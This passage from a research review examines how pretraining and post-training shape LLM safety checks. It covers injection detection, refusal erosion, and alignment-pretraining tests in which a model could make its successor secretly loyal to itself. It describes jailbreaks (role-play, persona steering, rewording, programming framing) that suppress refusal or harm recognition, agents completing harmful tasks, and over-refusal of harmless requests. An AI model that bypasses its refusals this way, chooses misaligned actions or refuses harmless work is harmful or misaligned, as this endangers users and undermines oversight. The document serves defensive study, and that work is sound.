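A rough calculation counts against that. At a stronger injection setting, Gemma's chat model detected 38.2% of injections without false positives. A base model with the same signal and a looser standard should report those injections too. It should also report at least 42.3% of the remaining 61.8%, since that is how often base Gemma reports an injection when nothing has happened. The total would be

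$$0.382 + 0.423 \times 0.618 \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. Base Gemma reported only about 40%. Incoherent answers might account for part of the shortfall, but a new default alone does not explain the difference.

The base model could still contain a signal that never reaches its answer, as chat models do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an experiment in which a single trained vector was added to Gemma's activations on every trial. Detection rose by 74.7 points on 100 concepts not used in training, again without false positives. Because the vector was the same on every trial, the information about whether there had been an injection had to come from elsewhere in the model.

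Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found another hidden signal in the chat model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. But when they converted the activations of later middle layers into word predictions, the probability of "yes" after an injection was close to 100%, before the last few layers suppressed it.

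Adding a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A low detection rate, including in a base model, may therefore mean that the question is poorly suited to the model.

Researchers could test whether pretraining already produces the signal by training the same kind of constant vector on the Olmo base and SFT checkpoints. If detection rose as much as it did in Gemma's chat model, DPO would mainly be connecting an existing signal to the answer, as in the second account of origin. If detection hardly rose, the result would favour the third account, in which post-training builds the mechanism. A simple probe for injections would be less informative, because an injected vector is present in the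 activations whether or not the model can use it.

### What the models are detecting

Some apparent detection could occur because injections make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any uncertain question, as *Detecting the Disturbance* found for strong injections into early layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw little change on questions with obvious answers. But injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the question about injections.

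Other results are hard to explain this way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* took pairs of concepts that Gemma could detect and injected the difference between them in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led Gemma to report an injection, whereas a simple push towards "yes" could work in only one direction.

Zou and colleagues used a task that avoids yes-or-no answers. On average, their models picked the right one of ten positions in 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had first selected the concepts that each model located best, so these rates overstate performance on arbitrary concepts. False positives also varied greatly. Llama 3.1 8B correctly reported no injection in 97% of control trials when the position labels were letters in order, but in only 13% when they were digits in random order.

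A model may also detect that something is unusual without identifying the cause as a change to its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could distinguish injections from ordinary trials, but they often labeled the strange prompts as injections too. They could not reliably tell injections from strange prompts even when "manipulated prompt" was one of the options.

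Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may have only a general sensitivity to irregularities, which is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection. The objection matters less for an internal check, which could usefully respond to any irregularity that tends to precede a bad output. But it makes the 0% false positive rates less impressive, because the control trials used undisturbed versions of the same prompt. A detector that responds to strange prompts would have many more false positives in ordinary use.

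The ability may also be limited to certain disturbances. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight chat models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the models whether their computation had changed. Their answers were no better than chance. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, had located injected concepts well above chance in Zou and colleagues' experiments. Yet probes that Ferrara trained for two of the models detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned for the task reported them almost perfectly. The original Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower after a real change.

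Self-report is therefore a poor measure of what a model detects, and a model's ability to detect an injected concept doesn't reliably predict whether it will notice other faults. The experiments on Olmo 3.1 show that preference training can produce accurate reports of injected concepts, but they did not test whether the same training helps a model notice a wrong word or a mistake in its own answer. Running the inserted-text test from Wang and colleagues on the copies trained with standard, shuffled and reversed preferences would test this directly.

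## Experiments that change the pretraining data

The DPO experiments on Olmo 3.1 could isolate the effect of preference training because most of the copies started from the same checkpoint. To isolate the effect of pretraining data, researchers similarly pretrain several models on different text, give them all the same post-training and compare the results. Any differences too large to be chance come from the pretraining text.

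A controlled training run can help show where these checks come from, because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Inspecting finished models can't establish this, because models such as Gemma and Olmo differ in many ways at once, perhaps including how many refusals got into their web text by accident.

Pretraining text can affect the check in the finished model even if the check didn't form in pretraining. The text might teach the model to refuse, or it might only teach the model to recognise harm, in which case post-training would have to connect that recognition to refusal. It might also teach neither, and only change how well the model retains what it learns in post-training.

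### Toxic text and the recognition of toxicity

Developers usually filter toxic text out of pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. They trained versions of Olmo 1B on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice.

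Their hypothesis starts from the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. For a concept whose direction is $v_i$, a vector of length 1, they define entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In one experiment, a toy transformer had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell towards their average of about 0.8 as it became more common. Steering along an entangled direction also disturbs the concepts that overlap with it. Filtering toxic text out of the training data could therefore make toxicity harder to control by making it rare.

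Results from the Olmo models fit this hypothesis. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. In models trained with 25% 4chan text, the probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than in models trained with none, but more of them were highly accurate.

The effect on later training was much larger. Before post-training, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text wrote more toxic continuations than the clean model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. After both models received the same DPO training, it scored 27.5 and the clean model scored 38.9. After SFT, the two scored almost the same (37.6 and 39.3).

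This is roughly what the second account of origin predicts, in which a model learns to recognize unwanted text during pretraining and preference training puts that ability to use. But a model can also become less toxic by writing blander text. The experiment measured toxicity in the output, so it doesn't show whether DPO taught the model to detect toxic text and withhold it.

### Refusals and moral lessons in the pretraining text

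In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) created new text about harm and used it to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers first rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the moderately harmful pages so that they explained the risks. In one example, an archive page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

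Maini and colleagues turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. To add variety, they replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They also turned these dialogues into articles, which they call moral education.

All the models then received instruction tuning that included safety data, after which they almost never gave harmful answers. The effect of pretraining appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the models further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often each model then gave a harmful answer to a harmful request.

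| Pretraining text | Harmful answers after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues explain that it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. That fits the 4chan experiment, but the gap was only five points, and two pretraining runs might differ by that much by chance.

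Each row adds an ingredient to the previous row's mix, so it is hard to tell how much any one ingredient contributed. Moral education may have helped because it gives reasons, as the researchers believe, or because it added more text about refusing. Training a model on the same amount of additional refusal dialogues instead would have distinguished between these explanations.

For the model in the last row, the researchers inserted special markers, called harmfulness tags, at about 5% of positions in harmful passages so that the model would learn to predict them near harmful text. This is the least clean comparison because the model also saw tagged examples during instruction tuning, so its post-training differed slightly from the others'. Pretraining still seems to matter, because a model that saw the tags only during instruction tuning gave harmful answers about 30% of the time.

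The tags also enable a decoding method called SafeBeam. At each step, it takes several candidate continuations and calculates the probability that the tag comes next after each one. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most likely continuation from the rest. Like the Latent Guard, SafeBeam uses the model's own recognition of harm, but a procedure outside the model acts on it.

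The base models are better evidence about where action can come from. Before any instruction tuning, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. Next-token prediction can evidently teach a model to avoid harmful continuations if the text contains enough examples. *Beyond Safe Data* reports the same effect for pretraining text with regular reflections on safety, and a second version of its method reduced successful attacks on the base model to 1.01%. But the ordinary base models in the two studies had very different rates on the same kind of test, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the setup.

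We know less about false positives. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics and found no increase in refusals. But *Beyond Safe Data* describes their model refusing to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, calling the style inappropriate, and refusing to help advertise diapers. Two selected examples don't show how often the model refuses harmless requests, but they are strange enough to suggest that it had partly learned to refuse regardless of harm.

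### Starting the safety text early or late

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data and model size to study when to introduce safety text. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One trained on the mixture with safety text from the start. Two others trained on only safe web text for the first 20% or 60% of training, then switched to the mixture. The last, labeled 100%, trained on only safe web text throughout.

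Under ordinary decoding, which samples each token from the ten most likely, the models that switched after 20% or 60% gave the fewest harmful answers, both as base models and after instruction tuning. The base model trained only on safe text gave the most. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning worked best at all three stages.

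Sam and colleagues also trained probes on the last layer to separate safe from harmful web text. The probes worked best on the model trained on safety text from the beginning. Its advantage was slight, but adding harmfulness tags made it much larger.

The probe results may explain why the two decoding methods worked best with different starting points. SafeBeam only needs the model to recognise harm, which the model with the earliest start did best. Under ordinary decoding, the model also has to act on what it recognises, and the model that recognised harm best didn't give the fewest harmful answers. However, against prompts that an algorithm had optimised to defeat each model, SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60% than at 0%, which doesn't fit this explanation.

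A later start also means less safety text, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing. Sam and colleagues reply that models with more safety text were not consistently safer, so the amount of text alone can't explain the results. But they compared only four start times, and their error ranges come from sampling each model's answers five times, which doesn't show how much two pretraining runs with the same start would differ. The evidence that a 20% start is best is therefore weak. The contrast between ordinary decoding and SafeBeam is more convincing because it recurs at all three stages.

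### The last 500 million tokens

Lu and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment on timing. They took a checkpoint of Olmo 2 1B that had read 49 billion tokens and made six copies, or branches. Each branch read another 500 million tokens from one source:

- educational web pages, the baseline
- web pages selected by a different filter
- writing about norms and how AI systems should behave
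- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs that mainly reward helpfulness.

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. The safety text had not made the model refuse more. DPO then lowered refusal in both branches. To measure the loss for a branch $c$ on a set of requests $b$, Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion as

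$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R_b(\theta_c^{\text{post}})$$

Here $R_b$ is the percentage of requests that a model refuses, $\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}$ is the branch after SFT, and $\theta_c^{\text{post}}$ is the branch after the next stage. Subtracting the final rate from the starting rate keeps a branch from looking more resistant just because it refused more requests at the start.

| Harmful requests | Erosion in the web branch | Erosion in the safety branch |
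|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The web branch ended at 57.3% and the safety branch at 64.2%. These figures exclude test requests that also appeared in the sources of the safety text, including nearly a fifth of BeaverTails.

Learning stock phrases can't alone explain the safety branch's results, because the text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. The mathematics and the other web pages gave no consistent protection either. However, the synthetic educational text protected refusal well on XSTest and somewhat on BeaverTails, which weakens the claim that safety content was responsible. After DPO, the overall refusal rate of the branch trained on the educational text was statistically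 indistinguishable from the safety branch's.

The order of the training data also mattered. Two further branches were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web pages, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal on the three sets of requests by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points when the safety text came last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points when it came first. Training on the web pages afterwards had apparently undone the protection from the safety text.

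The effect also appears with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used it to teach the two main branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, the drops were 18.2 and 10.5 points. With DPO on Pythia 1B, from a different family of models, they were 25.3 and 10.5 points.

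The protection weakened when the final window was a smaller share of pretraining. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, the 500-million-token window was about 1% of the tokens the model had already been trained on, and the safety text reduced erosion by 9.1 points (on the full test sets, without the exclusions). At 504 billion tokens, the window was about 0.1% and the reduction was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. At 4 trillion tokens, the window was about 0.01% and the reduction was around half a point. At the first checkpoint, a window of about 0.1% gave clear protection but one of about 0.01% gave almost none, so the model's maturity alone doesn't explain the weakening.

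A window of 1% is realistic for a large developer. For example, Olmo 3's mid-training is about 1.7% as long as the pretraining before it. It is unknown whether the effect would persist at that scale.

In Olmo, the final window seems to have protected a general tendency to refuse. On OR-Bench, the safety branch kept 11.3 points more refusal of toxic requests than the web branch did, but also 13.5 points more refusal of safe or borderline ones. It was therefore no better at preserving the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. The two branches' outputs also differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by a classifier.

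The Pythia results are more encouraging. After DPO, the safety branch refused 69.1% of harmful requests and the web branch refused 59.0%, while both refused about 38% of the safe or borderline requests. However, this comparison is less controlled because the two branches already had different refusal rates after SFT.

Lu and colleagues couldn't find what made the safety branch more resistant. DPO changed the weights by almost the same amount in both branches, and activations along a refusal direction didn't clearly separate them. Someone inspecting the two SFT checkpoints could easily have missed the difference.

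None of the three accounts of origin fits this result well. SFT installed refusal in every branch, at nearly the same rate, so the final window didn't create it. But the window affected how much refusal remained after later training. One stage of training may therefore produce a check while another makes it durable.

### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Pretraining text also contains many descriptions of AI systems, often ones that deceive people or resist control. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on such descriptions makes it more likely to behave that way. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from the data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a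 high-stakes decision and chooses either the responsible action or the harmful one.

Every model then received SFT and DPO based on Olmo 3's. The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action in scenarios that had matching synthetic documents. The post-trained models also had a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

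| Pretraining text | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 21% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 9% |

The training data had thousands of documents for each scenario, so a model could do well by remembering what the AI had chosen. Tice and colleagues therefore held out 1,503 scenarios, for which they wrote no documents. After post-training, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice in 31% of these scenarios, and the model trained on documents about aligned AI did so in 7%. The effect of the documents generalised, at least to other scenarios of the same kind.

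The timing results partly agree with those from the final-window experiment. Adding documents about aligned AI only in the last 1 billion tokens, half of which were synthetic, also lowered the post-trained rate to 9%. Those documents made up about 0.1% of the model's training text. At that share, Lu and colleagues' safety text clearly protected refusal at their earliest checkpoint, but the result at 504 billion tokens was uncertain. The documents about aligned AI may have had a stronger effect because they were written to match the test.

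The documents about misaligned AI had a less predictable effect. A model trained on them throughout pretraining was better after post-training than the ordinary model, but one trained on them only in mid-training was worse, at 42%. Training on bad examples can help, as it did with the 4chan posts, but it evidently doesn't always do so.

The large difference between 9% and 34% isn't evidence of an internal check, because a model could score well just by learning that AI systems in stories choose the responsible option. Tice and colleagues call such a tendency an "alignment prior", meaning the range of behaviour a base model draws on when it plays a particular role. To have a check, the model would have to represent one option as wrong and reject it for that reason. The experiment didn't examine activations. It also couldn't measure how often the model would reject an acceptable action by mistake,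 because every scenario contained a misaligned option.

Two other results support reading the score as a disposition. Training a model on narrowly unsafe data can make it misbehave broadly, and the documents about aligned AI didn't prevent this. The finished Olmo 2 7B, which was trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action in only 7.7% of scenarios under the same prompt. Its pretraining and post-training both differed from those of the experimental models, so we can't say which was responsible for the low score, but special documents in pretraining clearly aren't necessary for one.

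### What small models and synthetic text can show

The experiments with synthetic text show that pretraining can teach a model to refuse or to choose the responsible option, but not that pretraining on ordinary text does so. Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote much of the safety text for Maini and colleagues, had already been through Meta's post-training. A model that learns from Llama's refusals is therefore copying a check that post-training helped form. ChatGPT transcripts in web text raise the same problem.

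The 4chan experiment is more directly relevant to ordinary pretraining because people wrote the text it varied. It supports the claim that models trained on more toxic text represent toxicity more distinctly. It provides no evidence that training on people's toxic posts teaches a model to withhold such text. Without post-training or steering, models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic output.

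The models' small size also limits the conclusions. They had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and those in the final-window experiment scored about 25% on the four-option MMLU test, no better than guessing. A more capable model might learn a general idea of harm from far fewer examples. Heavier post-training might also remove the effect of pretraining in such a model. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and the other groups used fairly small fine-tuning sets.

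Many of the gaps are due to cost. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models took about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000, and they trained each one only once. Lu and colleagues avoided most of this expense by changing only the data in a short final window of pretraining, which let them repeat SFT and DPO three times for their main comparisons, but their approach can't show what a model learns in the first 99% of pretraining.

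A more informative experiment would vary the two parts of a check separately. Some models would be pretrained on harmful text and others wouldn't, and only some models in each group would also be pretrained on refusals. One copy of each model would then go through SFT with refusals, and another through SFT without them. Sam and colleagues came closest to this design, since they measured recognition, harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests in the same models. But their probes classified web pages rather than requests, and they didn't intervene on the probe directions to test whether the models' refusals depended on them.

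## Tests of whether a check acts when it is needed

Knowing where a check came from matters most if it helps predict when the check will work. A check has two parts, recognising a harmful request and refusing it, which can fail separately. A model that doesn't recognise the harm needs better recognition, while one that recognises it and answers anyway needs a stronger tendency to refuse. Several recent studies measure both parts on the same requests, mostly in chat models that have finished training.

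### Recognised but answered

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* extracts its harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and its refusal direction from the last token before the answer, which belongs to the chat format. The paper also examines requests that models handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that a model answered resembled those for harmful requests it refused, and activations for harmless requests it refused resembled those for other harmless requests. Just before the answer, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. In many of these mistakes, the model had therefore represented the request correctly but still responded wrongly.

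Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers from a model that would normally refuse, also weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal.

The refusal direction seems mostly to make the model write refusal words, the researchers said in a LessWrong discussion of the study. They were replying to a commenter who pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

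Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured how much of each signal survives when a role-play prompt surrounds a harmful request. They wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful request and subtracted the two average activations. Let $r$ be this difference for plain requests and $\delta$ the difference for the same requests inside a role-play. The surviving share is

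$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

which is 1 if the role-play leaves the difference at full strength and 0 if nothing remains along the original direction. In the later layers of three chat models, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 on the tokens of the request. At the start of the answer it was only 0.09 to 0.14 when the role-play had stopped the model from refusing, and 0.26 to 0.30 when the model still refused.

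This comparison is flawed for Llama and Qwen because their plain requests included a short system message that their role-play prompts lacked. The message probably doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemma showed the same pattern with no such message in either condition.

Changing the activations at the start of the answer could restore refusals, which shows that these activations affect the model's behavior. But one such change also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so it restored little of the models' ability to refuse only harmful requests.

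### When the harm signal disappears too

A jailbreak can sometimes stop a model from recognizing that a request is harmful. *HARC* compares three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Giving the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place. When the request was reworded, the harmfulness signal disappeared and the model complied, even though the refusal direction stayed active. Presenting the request as a programming task suppressed both signals. An active refusal direction evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal, and a monitor that reads only the prompt would miss some successful attacks.

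In the first two kinds of attack, the harmfulness signal was strong again once the model began to answer, but it was weaker for the programming tasks. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. They found the direction for this test by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may respond only to harmful text that the model has already written. The signal could still be useful, but a check that depends on it would have to interrupt an answer in progress.

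### Features and personas that block refusal

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) proposes one way that refusal can fail. About 99% of the features in a typical dictionary are inactive on any given prompt. Some have nothing to respond to. Others, which the paper calls "suppressed", would be active if different features weren't inhibiting them.

They first looked for features that support refusal. In each of five models, they switched off 50 candidates one at a time, and for 78% to 100% of the candidates, this turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. Two of the five were base models, which adds to the evidence that some base models contain components that support refusal.

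The researchers then compared refused requests with reworded versions that the same model answered. In Qwen3 8B, six of the ten features they examined became less active on the reworded versions, while suppression of those six features roughly doubled or tripled. When they strengthened the suppressing features without changing the prompt, up to 29% of refusals turned into harmful answers, compared with 5% when they strengthened random features by the same amount. Restoring a single suppressed feature rarely brought the refusal back, so refusal probably depends on several features at once.

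These results don't clearly separate the two parts of a check, recognition and action. Some of the features respond to a particular kind of harmful request, such as one for confidential information, so suppressing them could weaken both.

The model's persona can also affect whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the activations of two chat models. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. However, 56% of Llama's responses were incoherent or otherwise broken, so most of its lost refusals did not become useful harmful answers.

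Zhong and Li argue that the persona blocks refusal late in the network, after the model has computed the refusal signal. In their most striking result, removing the persona direction from Llama brought refusals back to 96.8%, but they removed it at the layer where they had added it, which simply cancels the intervention. Removing it two layers later restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there restored none. Better evidence is that adding the refusal direction before the persona had almost no effect, whereas adding it afterwards raised refusals to between 43% and 66%.

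The intervention was strong enough to break many answers, so it doesn't show how much personas matter in ordinary conversations. But the role-play experiments, which changed only the prompt, also found a weak refusal signal just before the answer. Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* expected refusal in a base model to depend on the role the prompt sets up. Chat models may have kept some of that dependence.

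### Agents that recognise harm only when asked

A model can also recognize that a task is harmful and fail to act on that recognition when nobody is attacking it. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer by reading screens and clicking. The researchers showed each agent the pages from a task and asked whether it should proceed or stop. Agents that reasoned before answering said "stop" on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and on 9% to 15% of closely matched harmless ones, a difference of at least 75 percentage points.

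When the same agents carried out the tasks, they completed 18% to 51% of the harmful ones, and they had answered "stop" to 81% to 89% of those. Agents that didn't reason first were much worse at recognizing harmful tasks, with a discrimination of 23 to 29 points.

Another test suggests that many of the agents continued because they were no longer using the information that made the task harmful by the time they had to act, rather than because they knew they were doing harm. When they were about to confirm an action, they answered "stop" on 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the fact that made the task harmful was on the current screen, but on only 2% to 14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier. A model that recognises harm when somebody collects the evidence and asks about it may not recognise it while working.

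### Predicting an error from the first step

Models can also recognize errors without correcting them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its solution to a mathematics problem would be wrong. They report the result as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC in the Olmo studies.

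The curve shows a probe's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. Discrimination is the curve's height above the diagonal at one threshold, while AUROC summarises all thresholds. If $s$ is a solution's error score and ties count half, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{correct}})$$

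Suppose three wrong solutions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong solution scores higher in five of the six wrong-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe scored about 0.95 when applied to the end of a complete solution. When applied to only the first reasoning step, before any error appeared in the text, it scored 0.787, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words of that step. The model expressed almost as much confidence in its wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5 on average) as in its correct ones (4.87).

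The gap between 0.787 and 0.59 is uncertain. The 0.787 comes from 89 solutions and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.634 to 0.840. The 0.59 comes from a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and a stronger classifier might score higher on the same text.

"Error awareness" may also be the wrong description of a signal that appears before the error, because the probe could be detecting that the problem is hard. To test this, Yuan and colleagues compared several solutions to the same problem. In the 3B model, wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48 and correct ones 0.28, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In Qwen2.5 14B, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.45. These comparisons used complete solutions, so the first-step signal could still mostly reflect difficulty.

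Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to improve the answers:

- Subtracting the error direction raised the 3B model's accuracy from 53% to 56% at best, and the strongest setting lowered it to 47%.
- Picking the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for picking the most common answer.
- Asking the model to revise gained one point, even when the experimenters asked only about solutions they knew to be wrong.
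- Replacing activations with ones from a correct solution lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and one way of blending the two lowered it to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their experiments show that editing the signal is a poor way to fix mistakes, but they don't directly test whether it is part of a check. Subtracting a signal that marks an error shouldn't be expected to repair the reasoning that caused the error. A better test would be to strengthen the signal and see whether the model stops to reconsider more often, then remove it and see whether the corrections the model normally makes disappear.

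Ward and colleagues found a direction that triggers backtracking but doesn't reliably predict it, which is almost the opposite half of such a check. Nobody has yet shown that a signal like the one Yuan and colleagues found feeds into such a direction.

The paper also says that reinforcement learning doesn't close the gap between detecting errors and correcting them. Its evidence is a probe that reached 0.852 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. That model learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, so the result can't show what reinforcement learning does.

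### Making refusal harder to switch off

If models often still recognize harmful requests when they fail to refuse them, developers could try to tie refusal more closely to recognition. HARC does this by fine-tuning a model so that the harmfulness and refusal directions are both active on harmful requests and both inactive on harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%, so the model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

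The improvement was smallest for harmful requests presented as programming tasks, where the success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The researchers explain that their method strengthens an existing harm signal, so it has little effect where that signal is absent. Training on only about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the connection.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead try to give the model several independent ways to refuse. They call ordinary models "fail-open" because losing one refusal direction is often enough to make them comply. Their training procedure finds a refusal direction, ablates it while the model processes harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It then finds another direction and repeats the process with both removed, and so on for ten rounds. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors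 that span all the directions found so far, each activation becomes

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

during training on harmful requests. On harmless requests, nothing is removed, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

Coalson and Hong's training reduced the average attack success rate across five chat models and six attacks from about 28% to 1.6%. Three of the four rival defences did significantly worse. The fourth, latent adversarial training, reached 2.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the models trained by Coalson and Hong complied with 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training.

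Removing all ten directions from their version of Llama 3 8B raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. When they trained another copy with only the latest direction removed in each round, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. The first version's resistance therefore came from training it with every earlier direction removed.

It is less clear that the model has ten separate ways to refuse. Only three of the directions, when added alone, stopped the model from answering nearly all harmless requests, and the last five were hardly active on any of the tested prompts. The model had also trained with these same directions removed, so the ablation test partly measures whether that training worked. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced mechanisms that a search for single directions can't find.

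A model with several ways to refuse may still depend on one way of recognising harm, so a harmful request that it fails to recognise could get past all of them. This training cut Gemma 2 9B's average rate of harmful answers from 47.5% to 4.6%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 21.5% of the requests in one attack that disguises the wording.

### Equal refusal rates with different histories

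A test of the finished model can also miss what will happen when somebody trains it further. Lu and colleagues found this with different text at the end of pretraining. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, tested it with harmful fine-tuning. They gave one copy of each model safety training, and trained another on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. They did this three times with each of three sizes of Qwen1.5 model.

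Copies with either history behaved almost the same, giving harmful answers to less than 0.5% of HarmBench requests. Yang and colleagues then trained every copy on harmful examples again. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after 200 examples.

| Model | Safety training only | Harmful training, then safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 32.9% | 44.8% |
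| Qwen1.5 7B | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The difference at 7B is smaller than the variation between runs, and the difference at 4B had disappeared by 800 examples. The second round of harmful training also reused the examples from the first. Some of the effect may therefore come from a model relearning familiar answers faster, which is weak evidence about its ability to resist new ones.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a difference before the second round. They translated activations from the middle and later layers into lists of the 20 most likely words and counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it. In the 4B model, the copies with the harmful history averaged 0.106 more such words per list, or about one extra word in every nine lists. The difference is small, and it measures how accessible harmful ideas are rather than how strong the check is. But it does show that models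 with equal refusal rates can still differ internally.

### Whether older recognition is more durable

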